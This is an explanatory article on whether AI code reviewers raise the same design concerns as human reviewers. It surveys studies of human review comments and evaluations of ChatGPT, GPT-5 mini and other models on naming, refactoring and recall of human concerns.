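# Do AI coding assistants raise the design concerns that human reviewers raise?

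## Code review and what counts as a design concern

In code review, developers other than the author read a change to a program before it joins the main code. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, describe how this usually works today. The author submits the changed code with a description. One or more reviewers read it in a tool such as GitHub or Gerrit, each in their own time, and write comments. They then accept the change, reject it, or send it back for rework and another review. On GitHub, the author submits the change as a pull request, and reviewers mostly look at its diff, which shows the lines added and removed.

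Reviewers point out bugs, but they also object to names, to the way one part of a program has to call another, and to code in the wrong place. Sometimes they ask why the change is needed. How far AI tools raise the same concerns is an open question.

Language models are now used both as coding assistants, which write or edit code on request, and as AI reviewers, which read proposed changes and post review comments. One product often does both jobs. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code as one of four AI reviewers and also used it, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, to revise code in response to the reviews. A coding assistant can object before any code exists, such as when someone asks for a function the project doesn't need, while an AI reviewer can object only after someone has written the code.

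Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that people cannot fully check themselves, often with the help of other AI systems. Code review is a good test case because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, human review capacity has not kept pace with the code that AI systems now generate. Projects have also kept years of human review comments, which show what a person would have said.

### One small change and four comments

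Take an invented example. A developer at an online shop opens a pull request with the title "Remind customers about unpaid invoices". The diff adds four lines:

```
+ def process(customer, flag):
+     last = customer.unpaid_invoices[-1]
+     if flag or last.due_date < today():
+         send_email(customer.address, REMINDER_TEXT)
```

The function picks the customer's most recent unpaid invoice and sends a reminder if the due date has passed. Setting `flag` to true sends the reminder regardless of the date. The function receives four review comments.

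A local defect is a fault that a reader can see and fix within a few changed lines. For example, a reviewer might write, "This crashes if the customer owes nothing, because the list is empty," and one extra check fixes it.

A reviewer might write, "`process` could mean anything. How about `send_overdue_reminder`?" This change would only help the next person who has to read the code, since the program runs identically under either name.

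"What is `flag`? People will write `process(customer, True)` and nobody will know what the `True` does. Can we have two functions?" This comment is about the interface, meaning what other code has to know to use the function. Changing the interface is easy now, but once forty other places call the function, all of them will have to be edited too.

The reviewer asks, "Doesn't the billing service already email everyone who is overdue, every night? Do we need this?" The reviewer could not have learned about those emails from the diff. If the reviewer is right, the author should delete all four lines, so the crash, the name and the flag no longer matter.

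The comments on the name, the interface and the need for the change are design-level concerns, a term that also covers structure and placement. The review comments require very different amounts of knowledge. Anyone who can read the language can spot the crash. Objecting to the name takes some familiarity with the project's vocabulary, and objecting to the flag takes some thought about future callers. To object to the whole change, a reviewer has to know what the rest of the system already does.

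### Functional and evolvability issues

Researchers classified review comments long before AI reviewers existed, and most of them use some version of the distinction between functional and evolvability defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, define a functional defect as one that "may cause system failure when the code is executed". An evolvability defect makes the code harder to understand, modify or extend, or breaks the team's standards, without changing what the program does. The crash above is a functional defect, and the bad name is an evolvability defect.

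Mäntylä observed nine review sessions at a company that makes engineering design software in C and C++, and collected the defect logs from 23 student reviews of Java classes. The company's reviewers reported 388 defects and the students 371. Excluding false positives (complaints that turned out to be wrong), evolvability defects made up 77% of the company reviewers' findings and 85% of the students'.

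Mäntylä and Lassenius divide evolvability defects into documentation (which includes names as well as comments), visual representation (indentation and blank lines) and structure. In the company, structure accounted for 55% of evolvability defects, documentation for about a third and visual representation for about a tenth. Among the students, documentation and structure had nearly equal shares.

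Structural problems divide into organisation problems and solution-approach problems. Developers fix organisation problems by moving or deleting existing code. Solution-approach problems require a different implementation, such as using an existing function instead of a hand-written one. Mäntylä and Lassenius think that spotting solution-approach problems takes "programming wit" and a good knowledge of the development environment, whereas a reviewer can often find organisation problems just by reading the code. The two groups of reviewers differed most on structural problems. The professionals more often noticed functionality that belonged in a different module, and occasionally that the software needed a new class. The students reported more unnecessary variables. Part of this difference comes from the code they reviewed, since a student exercise has few places where functionality could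 be misplaced.

The 77% calls for caution because it comes from a single company. One person also did nearly all the labelling, although Lassenius independently classified 95 of the defects and agreed on 82% of them. More importantly, the developers had all tested their code before the review, which had already removed many of the functional bugs. A team that reviews untested code would presumably see a different mix.

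Still, the ratio has held up. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified the edits that programmers made to their code during review instead of the remarks that reviewers wrote. They examined more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review every change and found two that did: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules. Across more than 1,400 edits, the split was again about 75 to 25, with the share of maintainability edits ranging from 69% in GROMACS to 81% in one of the ConQAT samples. Recent results are similar. In the dataset behind *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), 80% of review comments ask for refactoring and 19% for a bug fix, with some comments counted under more than one label. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) still cites roughly 75% as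 the figure for human reviewers.

Evolvability issues, which make up about three quarters of human review findings, include more than design concerns. A complaint about a misspelled code comment counts as one, as does a request for a blank line. In Beller and colleagues' data, the largest category of edit was changes to code comments, at 20%, while renamed identifiers made up 10%. Structure was a bigger part of the industrial findings in Mäntylä and Lassenius, where it accounted for 55% of the evolvability issues, which were 77% of all genuine defects. That is about 42% of all genuine defects, but it includes dead code and redundant statements as well as misplaced functionality. Most evolvability findings are small, and rather few concern architecture, the large-scale arrangement of a system into parts.

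The split also doesn't match the distinction between local defects and design-level concerns. Mäntylä and Lassenius class mistakes in how code interacts with other parts of the software as functional defects. They also include "larger defects" that can't be traced to a small set of lines, such as a partly implemented feature. The duplicate reminder in the invented pull request would be hard to classify under their scheme, because it is redundant code, an evolvability matter, but also affects behaviour by sending customers two emails a night.

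### What reviewers expect and what they write

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, give good evidence that reviewers care about large-scale design, even though so few review comments concern it. At Microsoft, they watched 17 developers and testers do reviews, interviewed them, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and categorized 570 review comments.

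Among motives for code review, 44% of programmers ranked finding defects first, 39% ranked improving the code in ways unrelated to correctness first, and 17% ranked finding a better alternative solution first. Managers who wrote "finding defects" often meant design errors as well as logic errors.

Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 code review comments into nine categories. Code improvements were the largest, with 165 comments (29%), split almost evenly among better coding practices, removal of unused code, and readability. Defects came fourth, with 78 comments (14%). Of those, 65 were about logical slips, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and only six, about 1% of all comments, were about high-level problems.

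Much of the gap between the 29% and the 75% of the earlier studies comes from a difference in denominators. Bacchelli and Bird counted everything people typed, including questions, answers and social remarks. If only their improvements and defects are counted, improvements make up 68% of the total.

They attribute the shortage of deep comments to reviewers often not understanding the change well enough to make any. Questions and clarifications were the second most common type of comment. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback. One respondent described that feedback as "more conceptual" and feedback from reviewers who don't know the files as superficial, such as comments on naming and mechanical style. Some interviewees admitted that they look for obvious bugs when reviewing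 code other than their own.

None of this research was about AI, but an AI reviewer that receives only a diff is in much the same position as a colleague who has never opened the file. According to the Microsoft evidence, such colleagues tend to report obvious bugs and style problems.

### How often people discuss design

In *An Empirical Study of Design Discussions in Code Review*, El Zanaty, Hirao and colleagues (2018) read all 2,817 comments in 220 reviews from two parts of OpenStack, an open-source platform for running cloud services. Only 9% of comments concerned design in Nova, which manages virtual servers, and 14% in Neutron, which handles networking. The shares were this low even though bots check the style and run the tests on every change, which in theory leaves reviewers free to think about bigger issues. Design comments were usually helpful, and 73% of them suggested a solution.

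In a thesis on the same data, *An Exploratory Study of Design Discussions that Occur During Peer Code Review*, El Zanaty (2019) adopts Brunet and colleagues' definition of design as how to organise a portion of code into abstractions and relationships. Renames don't count as design under that definition, so she put a reviewer's comment that a class "should be renamed to SimpleTenantUsage" in a separate readability category. Roughly 70% of the design issues in each project involve unnecessary complexity, redundant code or what she calls shallow fixes, where the author has repaired one symptom of a wider problem. The rest involve misplaced code, performance, side effects and tight coupling between modules.

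El Zanaty attributes about two thirds of the design issues to developers who did not know enough about the rest of the codebase. They wrote a function that already existed, or put a new one where nobody else could use it. The comment about the billing service raises the same kind of issue.

Design comments are a small share of all comments, but 33% of the Nova reviews and 35% of the Neutron reviews in the same sample of 220 contain at least one. Design discussion can therefore seem rare or common depending on which figure a writer reports. El Zanaty also trained a classifier and ran it on 2.5 million comments, which gave design shares of 4% and 6%. Its precision was only 59% to 66% in testing, so the hand count deserves more weight.

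Mahadi, Tongay and Ernst (2020), in *Cross-Dataset Design Discussion Mining*, compared studies that try to detect design discussion automatically. The reported frequency of design discussion ranges from 0.6% to 25%, with an average of about 14%. The low figure comes from searching commit messages in a set of KDE desktop libraries for architecture keywords. Two studies report the high figure. One of them, Brunet and colleagues' study of GitHub discussions, used the same definition that El Zanaty adopted but counted whole discussions rather than single comments. Because the average combines commits, chat messages, paragraphs and discussion threads, it doesn't mean much beyond indicating that design discussion is a minority nearly everywhere.

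The narrowest definition gives the smallest number. Li, Liang and Avgeriou (2022), in *Warnings*, looked only for comments about violations of a system's intended architecture. They started with about 567,000 comments from four projects, kept the 21,583 that contained a word like "layer", "violate" or "inconsistent", and read those by hand. They found 606 such comments, about one in a thousand of the original set. This is a lower bound, because the keyword search misses architectural objections like "why is the scheduler talking to the database?" Two of the four projects are Nova and Neutron, where El Zanaty and colleagues found 9% and 14%, so the difference comes from what the researchers counted rather than from the reviewing culture.

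| What counts | Out of what | Result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolvability defects | Genuine defects that reviewers found | 77% (company), 85% (students) | Mäntylä and Lassenius |
| Maintainability edits | Edits during review | 69% to 81% | Beller and colleagues |
| Code improvements | All comments | 29% | Bacchelli and Bird |
| Design, without names or readability | All comments | 9% and 14% | El Zanaty and colleagues |
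| Design, without names or readability | Reviews with at least one such comment | 33% and 35% | El Zanaty |
| Architecture violations, by keyword search | All comments | About 0.1% | Li and colleagues |

Studies of AI reviewers have the same problem. For instance, Zhang and colleagues' "Design" category covers only interaction with other parts of the software, such as the parameters and return values of an interface. They put readability and code organisation under "Maintainability". The same tool could therefore score badly on "design" in one paper and well in another, even if its behaviour didn't change.

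Developers don't value these comments equally either. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) reports a survey by Turzo and Bosu in which practitioners ranked types of review comment by usefulness. Comments on interfaces and on the solution approach made the top five, alongside functional defects, validation and logic. Documentation, code organisation and layout ranked lower. Design-level concerns therefore include both some of the most useful comments and some less useful ones, and an AI reviewer could produce many of the less useful kind.

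Counting comments also misses design improvements that reviewers bring about without mentioning design. *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2019) measured code smells, which are symptoms of poor design such as an oversized class, before and after review in seven Java projects. In 95% of the 365 cases it examined where a smell had become less severe, the reviewer had asked for something unrelated and the improvement was a side effect. Presumably AI reviewers can also improve a design this way.

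### Share, recall and uptake

Comparisons of AI reviewers with people rely mainly on three measures. Share is the fraction of a reviewer's comments that concern design. Recall of human concerns is the fraction of human reviewers' concerns that the AI reviewer also raises. Uptake is the fraction of comments that lead the author to change the code.

Suppose a project runs an AI reviewer for a month on pull requests that people also review. The people raise 40 design concerns. The AI reviewer posts 500 comments, 80 of them about design. Of those 80, four match a concern that a person raised, and pull request authors act on 16.

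| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 80 of 500 AI comments | 16% |
| Recall of human concerns | 4 of 40 human concerns | 10% |
| Uptake on design | 16 of 80 AI design comments | 20% |

Share is the fraction of the AI reviewer's comments that concern design, while recall is the fraction of the human reviewers' concerns that it also raised. The company selling the tool can correctly say that it makes twice as many design comments as the project's own staff, and that its share of design comments is higher than the 9% to 14% among OpenStack's human reviewers. A maintainer can also correctly complain that it missed 36 of the 40 concerns that people raised, which is a recall of 10%. Posting another thousand design comments would not raise the tool's recall unless some of them matched the missing 36.

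The other 76 comments may still have been useful. Authors acted on 16 comments and only four matched a human concern, so at least 12 led to changes that no human reviewer had asked for. Whether those changes were improvements is a question of precision, the fraction of a reviewer's comments that are correct and worth making. Uptake is a poor substitute for precision because an author can ignore a correct comment for lack of time, or follow a wrong one to get the change merged.

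Share is the easiest of the three to raise without improving anything. If the vendor switched off 300 of the comments about bugs, the share would rise from 16% to 40% without any new comments about design.

Recall is measured against the human comments, which are an imperfect standard. People overlook things, and a second person reviewing the same pull requests would not raise the same 40 concerns, so 100% is not a realistic target. Recall also depends on what counts as a match. Zhang and colleagues reject overlap in wording as a test, because two reviewers can describe the same problem in entirely different words. They also don't count two comments as a match just because they are on the same line.

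Uptake, at least, has a human baseline. In Beller and colleagues' study, developers acted on 91% and 93% of review suggestions in the two ConQAT samples and on 65% in GROMACS. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) cites a finding by Bosu and colleagues that 34.5% of comments in five Microsoft projects were not useful, which means about 65% were. The imaginary tool's 20% is poor compared with these figures.

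But the way researchers detect uptake can undercount useful design comments. Bosu and colleagues' rule, which the 2018 paper adopts, is that a comment is useful if it triggers a code change within one to ten lines of it. That works well for a missing check but badly for "this belongs in another module", because the edit happens in a different file. It works worst for the comments with the largest consequences, those that lead an author to abandon the change, because they leave no edit to find. El Zanaty found, using her rough classifier, that authors abandoned 31% of the Neutron reviews that contained design comments and 22% of those that did not; in Nova the figures were 29% and 25%. The design comment may not have caused the abandonment in any given case. But if the developer at the online shop reads the remark about the billing service, agrees, and closes the pull request, researchers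 who count nearby edits will record that the comment had no effect.

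## ChatGPT and human reviewers on the same 179 pull requests

The most direct way to measure how many of the human reviewers' concerns a model also raises is to have it review code that people have already reviewed. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) did this with GPT-4 Turbo, which they call ChatGPT, in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. They read the model's comments and the human ones and judged whether they recommended the same thing, whereas most earlier evaluations scored only how similar the wording was.

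The researchers took the 100 newest pull requests from each of 46 popular, recently active Python and Java projects on GitHub with at least ten contributors. They kept the merged ones that someone other than the author had commented on. They then sampled 739 comments from 240 pull requests, mixing lightly and heavily discussed ones. Two researchers independently labelled each comment with the improvement it asked for, such as renaming a variable or expanding a test. They discarded 292 comments that were unclear or asked for nothing (such as "thanks!"), which left 447 comments in 179 pull requests.

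Of the 447, 60% (266) asked for refactoring, which means rewriting or reorganising code without changing what it does. This category is wider than design, since it includes requests to delete stray spaces as well as requests to rename a constant or move a method to another class.

For each file that a person had commented on, the researchers gave ChatGPT the diff and the file as it was before the change. They prompted it to act as an expert reviewer, list any issue in the change or answer "none", and be brief. The model had the advantage of receiving only files in which a person had already found something to improve, but the disadvantage of not having access to the other files in the pull request.

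The researchers then compared each human comment with ChatGPT's review and gave the pair one of three labels:

- **Matched:** ChatGPT recommended the same improvement as the person.
- **Partially matched:** ChatGPT found the same type of issue in the same place, but proposed a different solution or was vague about it. For example, the person asks the author to throw an exception and ChatGPT suggests improving the error handling.
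- **Missed:** ChatGPT did not recommend the improvement.

One researcher labelled all 447 pairs and a second checked them. They disagreed on 99 (22%) and settled the differences by discussion, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

### Low recall for bugs as well as design

ChatGPT matched 45 of the 447 human comments, or 10%. Including partial matches raises the total to 103, or 23%.

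Crupi and colleagues found no relevant difference in how often ChatGPT matched reviewers' comments about refactoring, bug fixing and other matters. It matched 8% of the refactoring comments, and 10% of those about logging, object design and miscellaneous matters. Among the bugs that reviewers spotted, ChatGPT missed every mistake in an `if` condition and found only a few of the missing checks for null values.

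ChatGPT may still be slightly less likely to match human comments about refactoring than other comments. It fully matched 8% of the 266 refactoring comments, or about 21, which leaves about 24 full matches among the other 181 comments, or 13%. That gap could easily be chance, and the 181 comments include documentation and tests as well as bugs. The gap is wider when partial matches are included. Crupi and colleagues mention 47 refactoring improvements that both ChatGPT and the reviewers recommended, which must include partial matches because the whole study had only 45 full matches. That gives 18% for refactoring and about 31% for everything else. Documentation probably accounts for some of this difference, since ChatGPT repeatedly asked for more explanatory comments, and a vague request like that can count as a partial match. In any case, ChatGPT fully matched only roughly one in ten human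 comments of every kind, which doesn't fit the claim that AI catches defects and leaves design to people.

### Three small design comments

One concern that ChatGPT missed was about a constant's name in Apache Flink, a system for processing streams of data. A pull request changed the type of `DEFAULT_PERIODIC_COMPACTION_TIME`, which holds a period of 30 days, from `Time` to `Duration`, but the name still ended in `TIME`. The human reviewer asked the author to change the ending to `DURATION`. ChatGPT recommended no change, although the mismatch was visible in the diff and noticing it required no knowledge of Flink.

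In Jenkins, a server that builds and tests software automatically, an author added a check that a user ID was neither null nor blank. The line below the check, which the author hadn't changed, still passed the ID through a library function that replaces null with empty text. The reviewer pointed out that this call was now redundant. ChatGPT had the whole file, including that line, but missed the problem. This may be partly because it was asked to find issues in the change, and the redundant call was on an unchanged line.

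This was one of 42 comments in which human reviewers asked for unneeded code to be removed. ChatGPT could not have made some of the others. In one case, a null check was unnecessary because the reviewed function called another function that already made the same check, but that other function's code wasn't in the file ChatGPT received.

ChatGPT did catch a naming problem in Apollo, a system for managing configuration settings. The diff stored a single comment under the label `comments`, and the reviewer asked for `comment`. ChatGPT also pointed out that the plural wrongly suggested several comments. It had missed a similar mismatch between a name and the thing it named in Flink, so it could evidently notice such problems, but not reliably.

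ChatGPT did worst on method names, proposing none of the seven renames that human reviewers proposed. To test whether the general prompt was at fault, Crupi and colleagues wrote one that asked directly whether the names of the affected functions were meaningful and appropriate. It told ChatGPT to answer "ok" if they were and to suggest new names if they weren't. ChatGPT answered "ok" every time. It did the same when given similar prompts about unclear error messages and wrong `if` conditions, two other categories in which it had matched none of the human reviewers' comments. This suggests that the failures weren't caused by the lack of a specific hint, though the numbers are tiny and a prompt that offers "ok" as an easy answer isn't a very demanding test.

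### The comments that no person had made

ChatGPT wrote 1,290 comments on the 179 pull requests. Of these, 1,189 matched no human comment, even partially. Crupi and colleagues sorted them by type of issue and counted the pull requests in which each type appeared.

| Issue in unmatched ChatGPT comments | Pull requests with at least one |
|---|---|
| Bugs, robustness and error handling | 70% |
| Documentation | 38% |
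| Performance, memory and multithreading | 36% |
| Duplicated, deprecated or unneeded code | 34% |
| Code design principles | 21% |
| Understandability | 18% |
| Formatting, style and identifiers | 18% |
| Maintenance | 8% |

ChatGPT commented on bugs and robustness far more often than on anything else, whereas most of the human comments were about refactoring. Many of ChatGPT's other comments concerned design. In one pull request, it said that an options class was too tightly coupled to particular retry code and suggested making the behaviour configurable from outside. In another, it said that the method `createOrcPageSource` did too many things and should be split up. It also proposed renaming the parameter `useGroupAndVersion` to `isGroupAndVersionUsed` to make clear that the value is true or false.

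ChatGPT therefore missed most of the human reviewers' design concerns but raised different ones on the same pull requests. Judging from the few examples in the paper, its design comments tend to apply general rules (reduce coupling, shorten long methods, start the names of true-or-false values with "is"), while the human comments tend to depend on a particular fact, such as a type that has just changed. General rules can still produce good advice, although the suggested name `isGroupAndVersionUsed` is arguably no better than the original.

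How many of these comments were worth making? The first two authors inspected a random sample of 292 unmatched comments. They felt unable to judge 23 of them without knowing the project better, and classified the other 269:

- They called 115 (43%) meaningful, because they raised something the developers should at least consider.
- They called 68 (25%) not meaningful.
- The remaining 86 (32%) were generic. Some asked the author to double-check the change, some asked whether other changes might be needed, and a few only summarised the diff.

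In one of its meaningful comments, ChatGPT identified a real bug that human reviewers had missed. A pull request for Certbot, a tool that manages security certificates for websites, was supposed to shorten two long lists of domain names, one for renewed certificates and one for failures. But the second block of code put the shortened list of failures into the variable for the renewals. ChatGPT noticed that the code assigned the same variable twice.

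Other comments were wrong. On Ray, a framework for running programs across many machines, ChatGPT warned that two new log messages would duplicate each other, but they were in opposite branches of an `if` statement, so only one could appear. On another project, Thingsboard, it called an annotation redundant, wrongly claiming that a second method already had it.

If the sample is representative, ChatGPT made about 470 meaningful comments that no person had made, slightly more than the 447 comments people made. The 10% recall figure doesn't count any of these. But to find them, developers would also have had to read about 280 bad comments and 350 generic ones, which is why Crupi and colleagues expect ChatGPT to increase the time spent on review. They don't break the 43% down by type of issue, so the coupling complaints could be much better or much worse than the average.

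### More context and fewer matches

Missing context could explain ChatGPT's low recall, so Crupi and colleagues tested this with a second prompt. It contained the pull request's title and description, every changed file with its diff, and the files that the changed files import. For 24 of the 179 pull requests, the changed files alone exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). All the imported files fit for 119 of the remaining 155, and for the other 36 the researchers prioritized the imports of the most heavily changed files. They then repeated the manual comparison.

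| | One file and its diff | Whole pull request and imports |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed | 179 | 155 |
| Human comments matched | 10% | 4% |
| Matched or partially matched | 23% | 6% |
| Pull requests with no issue reported | 4% | 56% |
| Unmatched ChatGPT comments | 1,189 | 384 |
| Meaningful, of those judged | 43% | 31% |
| Not meaningful, of those judged | 25% | 48% |

ChatGPT did worse with the longer prompt, approving more than half of the pull requests without objection, although a human reviewer had found something to fix in every one.

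Crupi and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the low match rate to lack of context. That is fair for this model and prompt, but the second test changed two things at once. The model originally received a separate request for each file, whereas in the second test it apparently reviewed the whole pull request at once, so it had more to read and fewer occasions to comment. The result also doesn't show that the extra information was useless. A person who had to read every imported file in full before commenting would probably do worse too, whereas reviewers who know a codebase look up only the two or three places that matter.

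Later studies suggest that the choice of context matters more than the amount. Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, tested eight models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all scored lower with surrounding code and test information in the prompt than with little more than a summary and the diff. But the fullest prompt was only about 500 tokens longer than the shortest, so this hardly tested how well the models read a repository. *AACR-Bench* (2026) attributes many incorrect review comments to irrelevant code that an automatic search had added to the prompt. Context helped in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), which drew it from neighbouring code and similar changes. When a second model revised the code using the review comments, its exact-match rate rose modestly, by 3.76 percentage points, whereas ChatGPT's performance had collapsed.

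### How much weight the 10% can bear

The 10% is harder to interpret because Crupi and colleagues did not ask a second group of developers to review the same pull requests, so nobody knows how many of the 447 comments another person would have made. An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers gives some idea. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted bugs, structural problems and documentation problems in small programs. Developers working without AI help found a median of 50% of them, and GPT-4 found 42% on average. The developers also differed a good deal in which lines they commented on.

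GPT-4 came fairly close to people when the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a fault and the program was small enough to read in full. GPT-4 Turbo fell far short of them when the target was whatever a maintainer of a real project had chosen to mention. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, prompts and code. Still, it suggests that much of the 90% reflects disagreement about what is worth raising rather than an inability to see problems. This distinction matters a lot for design, because maintainers use their knowledge of the project to judge which names or duplication are worth a comment.

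The study also can't address the largest design question, whether a change should exist at all. Crupi and colleagues included only merged pull requests, on the reasonable grounds that these were more likely to have received a thorough review. This excludes every case in which a reviewer persuaded the author to abandon the change, so the 266 refactoring comments are about improving code that the project kept.

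GPT-4 Turbo was also old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as its shutdown date. The researchers' method is dated too. They sent a file and a diff, asked for a brief answer, and accepted the first reply. A current coding agent can search the repository for other callers of a function, or check whether the project already has a similar one, before it comments.

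Access to the repository would not help with the Flink constant, since everything the reviewer needed was in the diff, but a stronger model might well catch it. Lack of access is the main obstacle to catching the null check that duplicated one inside a called function, or a function that already exists elsewhere in the project. The 10% therefore can't be used as an estimate for AI reviewers in late 2026. A better estimate would require testing recent agents that can explore the repository, like the four that Zhang and colleagues tested in March 2026. Those agents' reviews led to fixes for between 20% and 32% of a different set of human concerns.

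## Names: judging a rename and proposing one

GPT-4 Turbo proposed none of the seven method renames that human reviewers had asked for in Crupi and colleagues' sample. A bad name ought to be one of the easiest design-level concerns for an AI reviewer to raise, because the evidence is often in the diff and a code editor can carry out the rename in seconds. A later experiment seems to contradict Crupi and colleagues' finding. In it, GPT-5 mini compared versions of code from before and after a rename or a small restructuring, and preferred the later version more than nine times out of ten.

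The two results conflict less than they appear to, because GPT-5 mini was given both versions and only had to pick one, whereas GPT-4 Turbo was given a single name and had to detect a problem with it. The later experiment also has a flaw that makes its main figure nearly uninformative.

### What a bad name costs

Experiments on whether longer names help programmers understand code have had mixed results. In work published in 2006 and 2007, Lawrie, Morrell and colleagues asked more than 100 programmers to describe twelve functions, some from textbooks and some from production code. Each function came in three versions, with full words, abbreviations or single letters as names. The programmers understood the full-word versions best, but in many cases the advantage over abbreviations was not statistically significant.

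*Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (Wilson, 2021) compares three studies from 2017. Hofmeister and colleagues found a 19% advantage for full words over both abbreviations and single letters. Of the other two studies, one found no difference between full words and abbreviations, and the other found none between full words and single letters. Wilson concluded that the issue probably isn't worth worrying about.

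These experiments mostly varied how informative names were, but misleading names do more damage. *How Developers Choose Names* (Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Avidan and Feitelson in which misleading names were worse than meaningless ones, such as consecutive letters of the alphabet, because they led programmers to make mistakes about the code. Arnaoudova and colleagues introduced the term "linguistic antipatterns" for misleading names, such as those that don't fit the type, number or behaviour of what they refer to.

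*Method Names in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) gives examples of inaccurate names from notebooks, which are documents that mix code with text and results. A method called `get_prediction` returns nothing. Another, `get_target`, returns a whole list of words, so `get_target_words` would be more accurate. The Flink constant that ended in `TIME` after its type had changed to `Duration` is a milder mismatch. A reviewer can catch all of these by comparing the name with the code next to it, without knowing the rest of the project.

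Butler and colleagues (2010) found that flawed names tend to occur in low-quality code, according to Feitelson and colleagues. This doesn't mean that renaming would remove bugs, since a programmer in a hurry may produce both bad names and bad logic. A bad name might still be a reason to look harder at the code around it.

In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) read 169 randomly selected code reviews from across Microsoft, containing 1,093 discussion threads. Reviewers suggested better names in 24% of the reviews and 9% of the threads. But only 1% of 1,000 commit messages from eight open-source projects mentioned a rename. Developers don't always mention renames in commit messages, but the gap suggests that people correct names during review more often than afterwards.

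In one Microsoft change, a reviewer objected that the parameter names `res` and `str` didn't convey enough, and the author changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Neither original name contradicted the code. Whether `res` is acceptable depends on how the team names parameters elsewhere, which a reviewer who sees only the diff can't check. So an AI reviewer that sees only the diff could reasonably flag `get_prediction` but accept `res`.

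### Two developers rarely choose the same name

Feitelson and colleagues gave 234 students and professional developers short programming scenarios and asked them to name the variables, constants and functions. Most participants were native Hebrew speakers fluent in English. Many read the scenario in Hebrew and wrote the names in English, so that the description would not supply the words.

The researchers then estimated how likely two developers were to choose the same name. If a fraction p of the answers used a name, the chance that two developers both choose it is p². Adding up p² for every name gives the chance that they choose the same name.

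In one scenario, 41 people named a function that checks whether a credit card customer has any benefits left this month. They chose 40 different names, one of which occurred twice. The estimate is therefore (2/41)² + 39 × (1/41)², or about 2.6%. At the other extreme, 28 of 35 people gave the same name to the data structure for a maze, and the estimate was 65%. The median over 47 cases was 6.9%.

Even that is slightly too high, because the formula can pair a developer with themselves. It would have given 2.4% for the benefits function even if all 41 names had been different. Two later experiments found similarly low medians, 6.0% in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) and 4.9% in *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021).

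Real reviewers would probably agree more often than this, because they have already read the author's words. When the credit card scenario was in English and used the word "benefit", almost everyone put it in the name, but they still combined it with other words in many ways, including `max_benefit`, `max_benefit_per_month` and `monthly_benefit_limit`.

A benchmark that measures recall of human concerns should match comments by the problem they identify, not by the name they propose. Suppose a human reviewer wants the function `process` from the invented pull request renamed to `send_overdue_reminder`, and an AI reviewer suggests `email_late_payers`. Both have noticed that `process` doesn't describe what the function does. A benchmark that requires the same new name will record a miss, and by that standard most human reviewers would miss most of each other's concerns too.

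The rule can also be too loose. When Feitelson and colleagues asked people what `pay(hours, rate)` does, 49 thought it calculates the sum to pay and 36 thought it transfers the money. A reviewer who points this out has found a serious ambiguity. An assistant that writes "Consider a more descriptive name" on the same line hasn't identified that ambiguity, so its comment shouldn't count as the same concern. A fair match needs the same identifier and the same fault, but allows any reasonable replacement. For names, then, Crupi and colleagues' figure that includes partial matches is the fairer of their two.

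People agree on which of two names is better more easily than they come up with the same name. In a second experiment, Feitelson and colleagues taught participants to choose the concepts for a name, then choose the words, then combine them. Two independent judges compared the resulting names head to head with names from the first experiment and preferred the new ones by two to one. The GPT-5 mini experiment also tested choosing between two candidates.

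### A test in which the right answer was always second

*High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini and LLaMA 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, on 146 real refactorings from open-source Java projects. Developers had renamed a variable in 62 of them and moved part of a method into a separate method, a change called Extract Method, in the other 84. The researchers gave each model the code before and after the change and asked which version was better for clarity, readability and maintainability, with "tie" as an allowed answer. They did not include the commit message or any other code from the project.

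GPT-5 mini preferred the refactored version in 91.8% of cases and LLaMA 4 Scout in 82.9%. Amorim and colleagues describe these figures as agreement with human reviewers. At least one model failed to prefer the refactored version in 33 pairs, and four researchers read the models' explanations to find out why:

- In 13 pairs, the explanation was "contextual blindness". The models judged the snippet on its own and ignored its connections with other code, such as data that several methods share.
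- In 10 pairs, the models drew sweeping conclusions about what the code did. For example, GPT-5 mini objected to a change in Graal, a compiler project, because the extracted method might "lose functionality", although it only gathered repeated checks in one place.
- In 8 pairs, the models treated neat formatting or tidy names as proof of quality.
- In 2 pairs, the model misread the prompt or judged the wrong snippet.

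Extract Method accounted for 24 of the 33 pairs, and the other nine were renames. Both models therefore preferred the new variable name in 53 of 62 cases (85%), which seems to be good evidence that they recognise better names.

But the original was always "code 1" and the refactored version was always "code 2", and Amorim and colleagues always counted the refactored version as correct. They describe no test with the order reversed. A script that always answered "code 2" would score 100%, higher than either model.

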